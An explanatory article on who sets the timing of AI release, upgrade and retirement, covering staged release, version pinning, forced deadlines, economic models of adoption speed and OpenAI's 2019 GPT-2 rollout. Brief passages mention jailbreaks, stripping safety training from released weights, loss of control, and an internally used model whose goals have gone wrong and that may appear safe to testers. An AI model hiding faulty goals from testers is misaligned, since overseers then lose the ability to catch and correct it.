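# Who decides when AI is deployed, upgraded and retired: staged release, upgrade timing and forced deadlines

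## What it means to control the timing of AI deployment

A developer trains a model, uses it internally for a while, and then releases it to outside users. Later, the developer gives more people access, replaces the model with a newer version, and eventually shuts the old one down. Controlling the timing of deployment means setting the date of any of these steps, or being able to delay it. Developers have most of this power, but cloud companies, business customers, regulators and government buyers each have some. Disputes over the use of this power mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because experience with older systems is a poor guide to them.

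Waiting before releasing or upgrading an AI system gives people time to find faults while those faults can hurt only a few people. It also preserves option value, the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. But everyone who would have used the system in the meantime goes without its benefits.

### Five decisions

Developers usually use a model in their own work before releasing it. Such use, whether or not a release follows, is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes employees who run versions with reduced safeguards (the measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters) and who may let the model write code or start training runs. The developer nearly always chooses the date of the first release, which ends this period of internal-only use.

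Any say that outsiders have in when AI is deployed comes mainly from laws, which vary in how much control they give. According to Kwon and Casper, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover internal use, but they leave key words such as "extensively" undefined. A regulator that issues permits, as California does for driverless taxis, has more control over the date because a company can't launch without one.

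Once some outsiders have a system, access usually widens through a list of approved users. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and chose which organisations would receive Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) recounts that external researchers could use only public models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave broader access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which combined identity checks with an invitation-only track. OpenAI says the programme grew to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, a description relayed in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). A developer can also widen access by function. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable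 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has different safety constraints and a restricted set of users. The process ends, if it ends, in general release, when any customer can use the system.

Developers draw up these lists themselves, but some researchers think someone else should. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to pick the early users, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) compare developers, regulators and an independent evaluation body as gatekeepers, and prefer the independent body. Developers are fast but lack independent oversight, while regulators have authority but are slow and use coarse thresholds.

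For upgrades, the provider decides what the new version is and when it is released, but the customer can decide when to move if it uses a pinned version, which is a fixed, dated version of a model that the customer can keep using until the provider retires it. A customer can instead use an alias, a name that stays the same while the provider changes the model behind it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 through several such changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, five documented a name that a customer could pin, and only two published a central list of the version behind each alias.

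Even when a customer pins a model, the provider can change the filters, standing instructions or request routing around it without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the safety documents.

A model is retired when its provider stops serving it. The provider sets the date and announces it in advance. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compared policies and found notice periods ranging from two weeks to a year. A cloud company that hosts another company's model may set its own retirement date. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives dates for the platforms that Anthropic operates, while Amazon sets the dates for its Bedrock service. The date can also differ by product. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but told users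 that the model remained available through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model.

The organisation that uses an AI system decides when to adopt it, through purchasing contracts, pilot projects and instructions to staff. A contract can also give it some control over when the system is later upgraded or retired. *AI Model Version Pinning*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, advises financial firms to obtain advance notice, a place to test new versions and a guarantee against forced updates, among other protections. Governments are buyers too. They set adoption dates for their own offices, and a large buyer can press a developer to accept its terms. Releasing a system doesn't determine whether or when organisations adopt it. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that knowing whether a system is available, and to whom, isn't enough to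 tell whether those people have the resources and skill to use it.

### What "staged release" means, and what a developer can take back

Staged release means making a system available in steps, with a decision before each new step. Developers can start with a weaker version or with a small group of users, and the emphasis has moved from the first approach to the second.

In its older sense, staged release meant publishing a model's weights in steps. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a suitable computer can use them to run it. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, so that findings from the smaller models could inform decisions about the larger ones (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Companies then began running models on their own servers and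 selling access, which lets a developer open the same model to more people in stages. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) accordingly defines staged release as giving access to a gradually broader set of actors, with outside auditors or red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) ahead of the public. Usage still varies, and one interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a sequence that runs from research papers to an API and then to the weights. A company that promises staged release therefore commits to little unless it also says what the stages are and what would stop it from moving to the next one.

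*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing generative AI into six levels, using systems released between 2018 and 2022. The right-hand column below adds the point most relevant to timing.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing has left the building |
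| Gradual or staged | Versions or access in steps | GPT-2 | Depends on what each step hands over |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney | Access |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 | Access |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Nothing |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM | Nothing |

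Staged release, in the second row, fits awkwardly because it is a path through the other levels. Solaiman also treats who gets access, whether selected users or the whole public, as separate from the technical form of access. For example, a developer can restrict a download to approved researchers or open a hosted service to everyone.

The break in the last column comes between the API and the download. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains it by the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who serves a model from its own computers lets people use the tool only in the ways it permits. A developer who publishes the weights gives away the information too, and cannot take it back or prevent a recipient from passing it on. Withholding part of the code doesn't preserve much control. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece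 of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

A host can update filters, cut off a user, watch for abuse or shut the system down, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that none of these controls remains once people have downloaded the weights. Safeguards inside the model offer weak protection, because anyone with the weights can remove them with further training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. After publishing weights, a developer can still release a better version, but it can't make anyone upgrade and it can't retire the old one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that a laboratory's release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. That is workable for a hosted model, but once weights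 are published, a reopened decision can only apply to the next model.

Hosted access also has weaknesses. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Users share passwords, and some find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Withdrawing access does not undo what people have already done with the system, but the host can still stop further use as long as it keeps the weights secure.

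### One customer-service system, from release to retirement

Suppose a developer called Arden has built a model, Arden 3, and a railway company, Norrail, wants it to handle refund claims for late trains. Both companies are invented.

Arden's staff have used the model internally for two months. Before the first release, Arden's testers look for jailbreaks and find one that makes the model reveal other customers' details. At this point Arden's management can stop the deployment without affecting any passenger. Norrail doesn't know the model exists. A regulator could intervene only if the law let it refuse Arden a permit, or at least required Arden to send it a report.

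Arden fixes the fault and gives twenty companies, including Norrail, access to the model. Norrail runs it on old claims with the names removed, while Arden monitors traffic from all twenty companies for misuse its own testers didn't anticipate. Arden can now postpone general release if it dislikes what it sees. The twenty companies can report problems, but they have no vote on when general release happens.

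Adoption comes next. Norrail sends one in fifty live claims to the model, and a clerk approves each answer before any money is paid. The head of customer service can end the trial at any time, but this is harder for her if the board has already announced when the clerks will leave.

A year later Arden releases Arden 4. Norrail has pinned Arden 3, so it keeps using that version until it chooses to upgrade. It tests both versions on 400 old claims. Arden 3 decides 376 correctly and Arden 4 decides 384, but Arden 4 gets 11 claims wrong that Arden 3 got right. Each of these is a regression, a task that the old version did correctly and the new version does not. All 11 involve season tickets, so the new version would fail the railway's most regular passengers, a problem not visible in the total score. Norrail postpones the upgrade and rewrites its instructions to the model. It then gives Arden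 4 a small share of live claims, ready to switch back if something goes wrong. FINOS recommends the same procedure, a canary release with a rollback plan.

Then Arden announces that it will retire Arden 3 in 60 days. Norrail cannot stop the retirement, and after that it will have no old version to roll back to. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes notice periods as time for customers to evaluate replacements and finish moving, though OpenAI reserves the right to shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. If the season-ticket fault is still there on day 60, Norrail can accept it, buy a rival's model that it has tested even less, or, if it has kept some clerks, give the claims back to them.

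### Four sources of a forced schedule

Norrail's 60 days are a forced schedule, meaning a date for release, upgrade, retirement or adoption set by someone other than the people who must test or use the system. A provider's retirement date is an unusually strict source of such schedules. A company can keep running an old software library after its makers lose interest, but every request to a retired model fails, as Kim stresses.

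A competitor's launch sets no deadline, but it gives a developer more reason not to wait, and its effect is hard to prove from outside. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and opened it to paying users and API customers the same day. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on an overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes the comparison with Fable 5.2. These facts fit both a release hurried by rivals and an ordinary release of a finished product, and only evidence about whether OpenAI cut any tests short could tell the two apart.

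Legislators create a third kind of deadline when they write a date into a statute. Kwon and Casper report that the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the code of practice explaining how to meet them appeared on 10 July. A statute can also bind the reviewing agency, as well as the company, if it gives the agency a fixed time to decide.

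The remaining source of deadlines is an order from a minister, military command or chief executive that sets the date by which everyone below them must be using a system. Examples are the deadlines for South Korea's AI textbooks and the Pentagon's 30-day rule. The people best placed to find a fault work for the person who set the date, so a tester who wants more time has to ask a superior to reverse a decision.

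## Arguments and economic models on the speed of deployment

A forced schedule does damage only if waiting would have been worthwhile. That depends on what people would have learned by waiting, whether they could still have acted on it, and what others would have lost or done in the meantime. Economists who have modeled the problem formally give advice ranging from decades of gradual adoption to immediate full use. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

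### Arguments for taking time

Some harms take a while to appear, however closely people watch. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of a new social media algorithm, which can seem innocuous at first and have broader effects on behaviour later. A developer who gives everyone access in the first month exposes everyone before evidence of these later effects is available. But waiting without any use may reveal very little, because an algorithm that nobody uses doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The argument therefore supports limited early use better than a complete pause.

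Other steps are hard to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that they harm learning. Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case. Delaying such steps preserves option value. However, many deployments are reversible, and people can pay to make more of them reversible, as Norrail, the invented railway, could do by keeping some of its clerks. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay particular steps, but not all deployment.

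The people who would have to deal with misuse also need time. Software maintainers have to fix the flaws that a model can find, and legislators take even longer to act. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss this "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than law, and argue for radical efforts to keep options open in case AI transforms society.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that many defenders cannot prepare for a model they have never used. It also considers a compromise in which public models stay permanently behind the best ones, so that defenders have stronger tools than attackers. The post accepts that this might be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. However, the gap would be expensive and hard to maintain, and if public capabilities later jumped, society might be less prepared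 than after a series of small steps.

### Arguments for moving sooner

Delaying deployment deprives people of the system's benefits. Gans thinks the evidence for these benefits is already better than the evidence for harm, citing studies in which AI tools raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Acemoglu and Lensman offer a partial answer, which is that if a technology keeps improving quickly, most of its value lies in the future, so a short delay loses a small fraction of the total. This argument applies to society as a whole, and the same delay can still harm a patient who needs a diagnosis this year.

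Advocates of waiting face a more awkward objection, that some knowledge comes only from use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that the risks are real and said that the long-term ones are hard to imagine precisely, but held that the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn". Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without a real market. A laboratory test can also overlook benefits, for example by showing that a chatbot makes school assessment harder but missing the personal tuition that pupils would later get from it.

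The best argument for releasing systems to the public gradually, with frequent small improvements, is that users and institutions can adapt to each step and report what goes wrong before the next. But this doesn't settle how much to release at each step. Guerreiro and colleagues treat Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of learning through limited release. They also warn against leaving the choice to developers, who may be too optimistic about their products and don't bear all the harm if they are wrong.

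If a careful developer delays release, a careless rival's system may reach the public first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that a leader could delay somewhat without losing its lead. Releasing a system can also help rivals. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains that competitors can use a public model to automate their own research or train new models on its outputs, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Holding a model back may therefore protect a developer's lead as well as reduce it.

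A developer or official who decides when others get a system also gains power, because they can use it first, favour some customers, or attach unrelated conditions. Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, a risk that Gans acknowledges when discussing a proposal for licensed private regulators. These risks are a weaker objection to outside control than they seem, because without an outside gatekeeper the developer would decide alone.

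Economists disagree about whether anyone needs to approve AI deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected harm that firms there ignore, so that nobody needs permission to proceed. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that taxes fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, because a regulator who can't observe what developers believe can't set the tax correctly. They prefer that the regulator first allow release or require a test on a limited group of users, and then use the results to permit wider release or order withdrawal. Publishing the grounds for both decisions in advance would narrow the regulator's discretion, but somebody would still have to judge the results.

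### The gap between internal and public models

Unlike these arguments, the main argument of *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous but holds that delaying public release addresses the wrong source of danger.

The argument begins with a developer that trains a model and uses it internally to do AI research. That research produces a more capable successor, whose goals depend on the model that helped build it. If those goals have gone wrong, or if a few insiders have shaped them to serve themselves, the successor will have the fault before any outsider sees it. A safety test just before public release may come too late. The system may be able to appear safe, and the testers will be under pressure to release something so useful.

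A long delay leaves the public and most officials judging AI by models that are months out of date. It also keeps outside safety researchers from studying the strongest systems. The post argues that early access for selected partners probably would not solve this, since most of the benefit comes from broad awareness of what the systems can do. It recommends that developers and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models nearly able to automate AI research, it recommends public release before internal use in research, the reverse of the usual order.

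It therefore raises concerns about laws that attach conditions to public release and about making developers liable for substantial harm. Internal use seldom harms outsiders directly, so a developer afraid of lawsuits might delay public release while continuing to use the system internally.

The post acknowledges that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short run. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, although refusals can block dangerous biological help while hindering defenders less. A delay to public release might also be a politically useful first step towards slowing everything else, and the author asks people who support it for that reason to say so. These arguments rest on a forecast, in a post that its author calls unpolished and might revise. But even if the forecast is wrong, a rule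 that applies only at public release does not restrict what the developer does beforehand.

### A worked example

Invented numbers help show what waiting and testing are worth. Suppose full use of an AI system yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 0.3 probability that it also does 40 units of harm in each period. Full use in the first period would reveal for certain whether the system is harmful. Future units count as much as present ones, and not using the system is worth 0.

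| Choice in period one | Value in period one | Expected value in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, which people can stop | 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 5 |
| Full use, which nobody can stop | −2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = −2 | −4 |
| Pilot at one tenth scale, certain to reveal the harm | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 6.8 |
| Pilot at one tenth scale, half a chance of revealing it | −0.2 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 | 2.3 |

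Full use loses 2 units on average in period one. It is still worth starting if people can stop it, because they then gain 10 units in the 70% of cases where the system is harmless and lose nothing more in the rest. If they can't stop, they learn the same information but can't act on it. The difference of 9 units between the first two rows is the value of being able to stop.

The calculations for the pilots assume that people can withdraw the system from the tenth who have it, and that they move to full use if the pilot finds nothing. A pilot with a 50% chance of revealing the harm misses it in 15% of all cases (half of the 30% in which the system is harmful), and the harmful system then goes into full use. This is why the last pilot is worth so much less than the one above it, although both cost 0.2 to run.

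If *q* is the chance that the pilot reveals a harm that exists, the pilot's total value is 9*q* − 2.2. It is worth running only if *q* is above about 24%, and it beats a full launch that people can stop, which is worth 5, only if *q* is above 80%. A pilot's value therefore depends on what it can reveal, however small and cautious it is. For example, Norrail's trial couldn't find the season-ticket fault if it left out season tickets.

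### Gans: learning from use

The first two rows of the table apply Gans's model. A planner, who decides for society as a whole, chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit *b* per unit and, with probability *p*, a larger harm *d*. If the harm is real, the chance of discovering it in period one equals the scale of use, so it is zero with no use, 50% with half use and 100% with full use.

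When the planner can reverse the decision, full use in period one is worth

b − pd + β(1 − p)b

where *β* is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of using the system now. The last is the benefit of continuing if it turns out to be harmless. The total is positive when *p* is below (1 + β)b / (d + βb). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof implies a plus.) In the worked example the limit is 20/50, or 40%, so a system with a 30% chance of being harmful passes, even though using it for one period loses money on average. The planner accepts that loss in order to learn.

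This result depends on the assumption that discovery rises in proportion to use. A pilot at one tenth scale then has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, well under the 24% it needs, which is why Gans's planner chooses full use or none when the decision is reversible. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. That advice is sensible if small trials reveal more than they do in the model.

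Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small pilots are more informative for their size than large ones. To get the chance of learning, their model divides the pilot's size by the size that guarantees an answer and raises the result to a power below one. If that power is one half, a pilot one-tenth of that size has a 32% chance of revealing the harm and is worth about 0.6 in the worked example. Whether to run the pilot at all therefore depends on a fairly technical assumption about how the chance of learning rises with pilot size.

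If deployment can't be reversed, Gans advises a planner who expects the system to be beneficial to be more cautious, because it can't be withdrawn if it proves harmful. A slightly pessimistic planner may still accept some use to learn more about the system. The expectations in the worked example are too pessimistic for that, so under Gans's rule an irreversible launch would not be justified at any scale.

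He then replaces learning from use with "lab learning", in which tests find harm at a rate unrelated to how many people use the system. Learning no longer gives the planner a reason to hurry. If the decision is reversible, learning has no effect on the first period. If it is irreversible, learning can only be a reason to delay.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman use that second kind of learning in a model of an economy with many sectors and no fixed end date. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

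A sector should switch when its gain today exceeds the loss it risks. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the gain, which is the new technology's output *N* minus the old one's output *O*. The terms before the bracket are the probability *p* that a disaster is coming, the rate *λ* at which it would arrive, and the chance *η* that the sector would be stuck. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck, which is all the old technology's future output plus the damage in excess of the new one's output, where *D* is damage as a multiple of that output. People discount the future at rate *ρ*, and the old and new technologies grow at rates *gₒ* and *gₙ*.

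Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first. The others follow, slowly at first and then faster, as *p* falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it happens, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage between one and five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under their formula, about 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years and 78% after 40.

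At 3.8% growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years, and after 40 years only about 30% of sectors have switched. The abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* calls it paradoxical that faster growth slows adoption. The result follows from assuming that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster growth makes being stuck with it much worse, and that a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are so large. If damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

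Private firms switch too early in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. They can also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all sectors can slow everyone down, but it can't correct the order. A "regulatory sandbox" can correct it by leaving low-damage sectors free to switch and barring the others until a set date.

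The 40- and 60-year figures illustrate the model but are a bad guide to any actual release, because the growth rates and damages are guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that early adoption might produce useful knowledge and that effective measures against misuse could make faster adoption optimal.

### Option value for a customer

A company buying AI faces a smaller version of this choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, running a pilot, and waiting a year to see how good the next models are. Tewari works at an investment firm, and the paper presents a theoretical model without data on what companies do.

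Suppose installing a system costs 100, and next year's models will make it worth either 60 or 180, with equal probability (these numbers are also invented). A company that commits to installing it next year regardless expects a profit of 20. A company that waits to learn the value installs it only if it is worth 180, so it expects half of 80, or 40. If the possible values are instead 20 and 220, committing still yields an expected 20, but waiting yields 60. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the option not to install more valuable, but a company that waits gives up this year's use of the system.

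In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting when what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. The company learns things it will need with any later AI model, such as how to prepare its data and check the answers. Faster progress can make a company postpone full deployment, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, but in Tewari's model the reason is that a system installed today may capture only part of next year's improvement. A company that can cheaply swap one AI model for another therefore has less reason to wait.

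### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a limit that moves with the evidence

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The two can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used a product for long enough. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

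The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. It chooses a path of technology levels, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, to maximise

E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ never below ℓₜ₋₁

Here *V* is society's expected payoff in a period, given the belief *μ* about whether the technology is good, and *β* discounts later periods. The regulator then uses its preferred path as a cap, which it revises as evidence arrives. The paper calls this an adaptive speed limit. The company may move at any speed up to the cap and pays nothing.

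The main theorem is that no rule gives society a better worst-case result than the adaptive speed limit, across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of eagerness the model permits. The intuition is that the company is more eager than society, so if it voluntarily stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and society gains from that restraint too. A second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later point.

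Most of this depends on the company being the more reckless party. A company that was too cautious would need encouragement, which a cap doesn't provide. The regulator must also be able to observe the level of the technology and enforce the limit. The theorems give the form of the rule but no numbers, so regulators with different beliefs could set very different caps. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 public call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

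### Gan: time is worth what safety research makes of it

In the models discussed so far, time is useful mainly because it brings new information. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead examines how much protection people can build in the time available. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) The paper responds to proposals for slowing frontier development, including one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It concerns how fast a developer improves its best model, which is decided before any release.

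The developer divides its computing power among customers, research on capability and research on safety. The danger of an irreversible loss of control over AI, per month, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e⁻ˢ

*F* is the capability of the best model. The term *h* is the danger of operating such a model, which accumulates while the developer stays at that level. The term *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both dangers, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves them.

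A regulator makes two promises. One is a ceiling *c* on the monthly danger. The other is a deadline, a limit on how many months late any level of capability may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake. To meet the ceiling at the final capability level, the developer needs safety knowledge of at least ln(h/c). If *r* is the most it can learn in a month with all its computing power on safety, development must last at least

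T ≥ ln(h/c) / r

Gan takes the model's numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The final model's danger, before any protection, is about 57 times the ceiling. Since ln 57 is about 4.05 and *r* is 0.236, the developer needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer would need more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires safety research to be at least 57% as productive as assumed.

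One policy that comes close to this limit is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years.

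The timing of a pause also matters. An extra month reduces all the danger still to come and adds a month with the current model, so its net value is

mA − w

where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of standing still. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative shortly before month 16, when the model is already dangerous and little development remains to protect. Pausing late is better only under further assumptions. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best start for a year's pause moves to about month nine.

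The result depends on knowing a minimum for the productivity of safety research, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. A regulator who can't rule out very low productivity can't honestly promise both a strict ceiling and a short delay. The 8% and 75% figures are based on the scenario's guesses and are not forecasts.

### Where the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between Acemoglu and Lensman on one side and Gans on the other, over whether evidence of harm arrives without widespread use. The answer varies with the harm, so neither side is right about AI in general. A developer can search for jailbreaks in a laboratory, but can't find out there how ten years of chatbot use affects schoolchildren. Gans usefully suggests asking whether the process under study works the same way in the laboratory as outside. It often does for drugs and building materials, but often doesn't when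 people change their behaviour in response to the product. This favours testing before release for harms that can be studied in a laboratory, and an early but limited release for those that can't, provided that somebody can still withdraw the system.

Gan and Acemoglu and Lensman all favour delay in their main examples, but their models imply different judgements of an idle pause. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn simply because time passes without a disaster. In Gan's, a pause that gives all computing power to customers produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate, while the danger from the existing AI model continues. On Gan's view, a developer or government that asks for more time would have to say what work will fill it.

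The models also differ in how they treat public release. Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, ties harm to how widely people use the technology, so limiting use limits harm. Gan's equation has no term for the number of customers. In it, the danger comes from the developer's best model and each step beyond it, and keeping that model from the public reduces the danger only if the freed computing power goes to safety research. The first approach better fits concerns about misuse by customers. For loss of control during internal use, Gan's equation supports the conclusion of *Beware delaying public deployment* that delaying public release alone achieves little.

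## GPT-2 in 2019: one model released in four steps

In 2019 OpenAI tried to learn about the harms of its text generator GPT-2 from limited use before publishing the most capable version. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. When a user typed an opening, GPT-2 could continue it fairly coherently for several paragraphs. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, listed possible misuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam.

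### From February to November

OpenAI measured the four sizes of GPT-2 in parameters, another name for weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Larger versions could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Much less open to misuse than the largest version, and many others could already train something similar |
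| August | 774 million | Useful applications had appeared and monitoring had found no misuse, but partners were still studying the largest version |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but gave no plan for four steps. In May it adopted the term "staged release" and began sharing the two largest versions with selected researchers. It listed the factors it was weighing, such as ease of use, signs of misuse and the likelihood that others would build the same thing, but set no threshold for any of them.

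The official purpose of waiting was to give OpenAI time to study the risks and everyone else time to prepare. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports two further motives from interviews with OpenAI staff. A senior member said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", because the staff thought researchers should practise caution before models became really dangerous. The staff had also noticed a Google blog post from January 2019 that described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar model. They expected Google to release such models in the normal way and wanted to shape the discussion first, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce GPT-2 early even while holding most of the model back.

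### What readers believed

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether GPT-2 could write credible news. For their first survey, they gave the version of GPT-2 that was public at the time the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a seized North Korean ship. They generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the article.

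Their article, republished in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, reports that 83% of those who read the original text found it credible, compared with 72% for the best continuation and 58% for the worst. About a quarter of the original text's readers said they would share it on social media, and the proportion was about the same for the least credible continuation.

In the comparison of 72% with 83%, the 72% is for the best of 20 texts, and that text followed two paragraphs by a professional journalist. Solaiman and colleagues report about 66% for selected texts from the 355-million version. Kreps and McCain selected texts deliberately because a propagandist would do the same. The survey therefore shows what a person could do with GPT-2 more than what GPT-2 could do unattended.

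A second survey, in October, used stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program stripped out advertisements and other clutter. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per version on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest.

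The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Of the largest version's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second-largest. Many readers excused inaccuracies because the story seemed plausible, though one objected to a text in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars.

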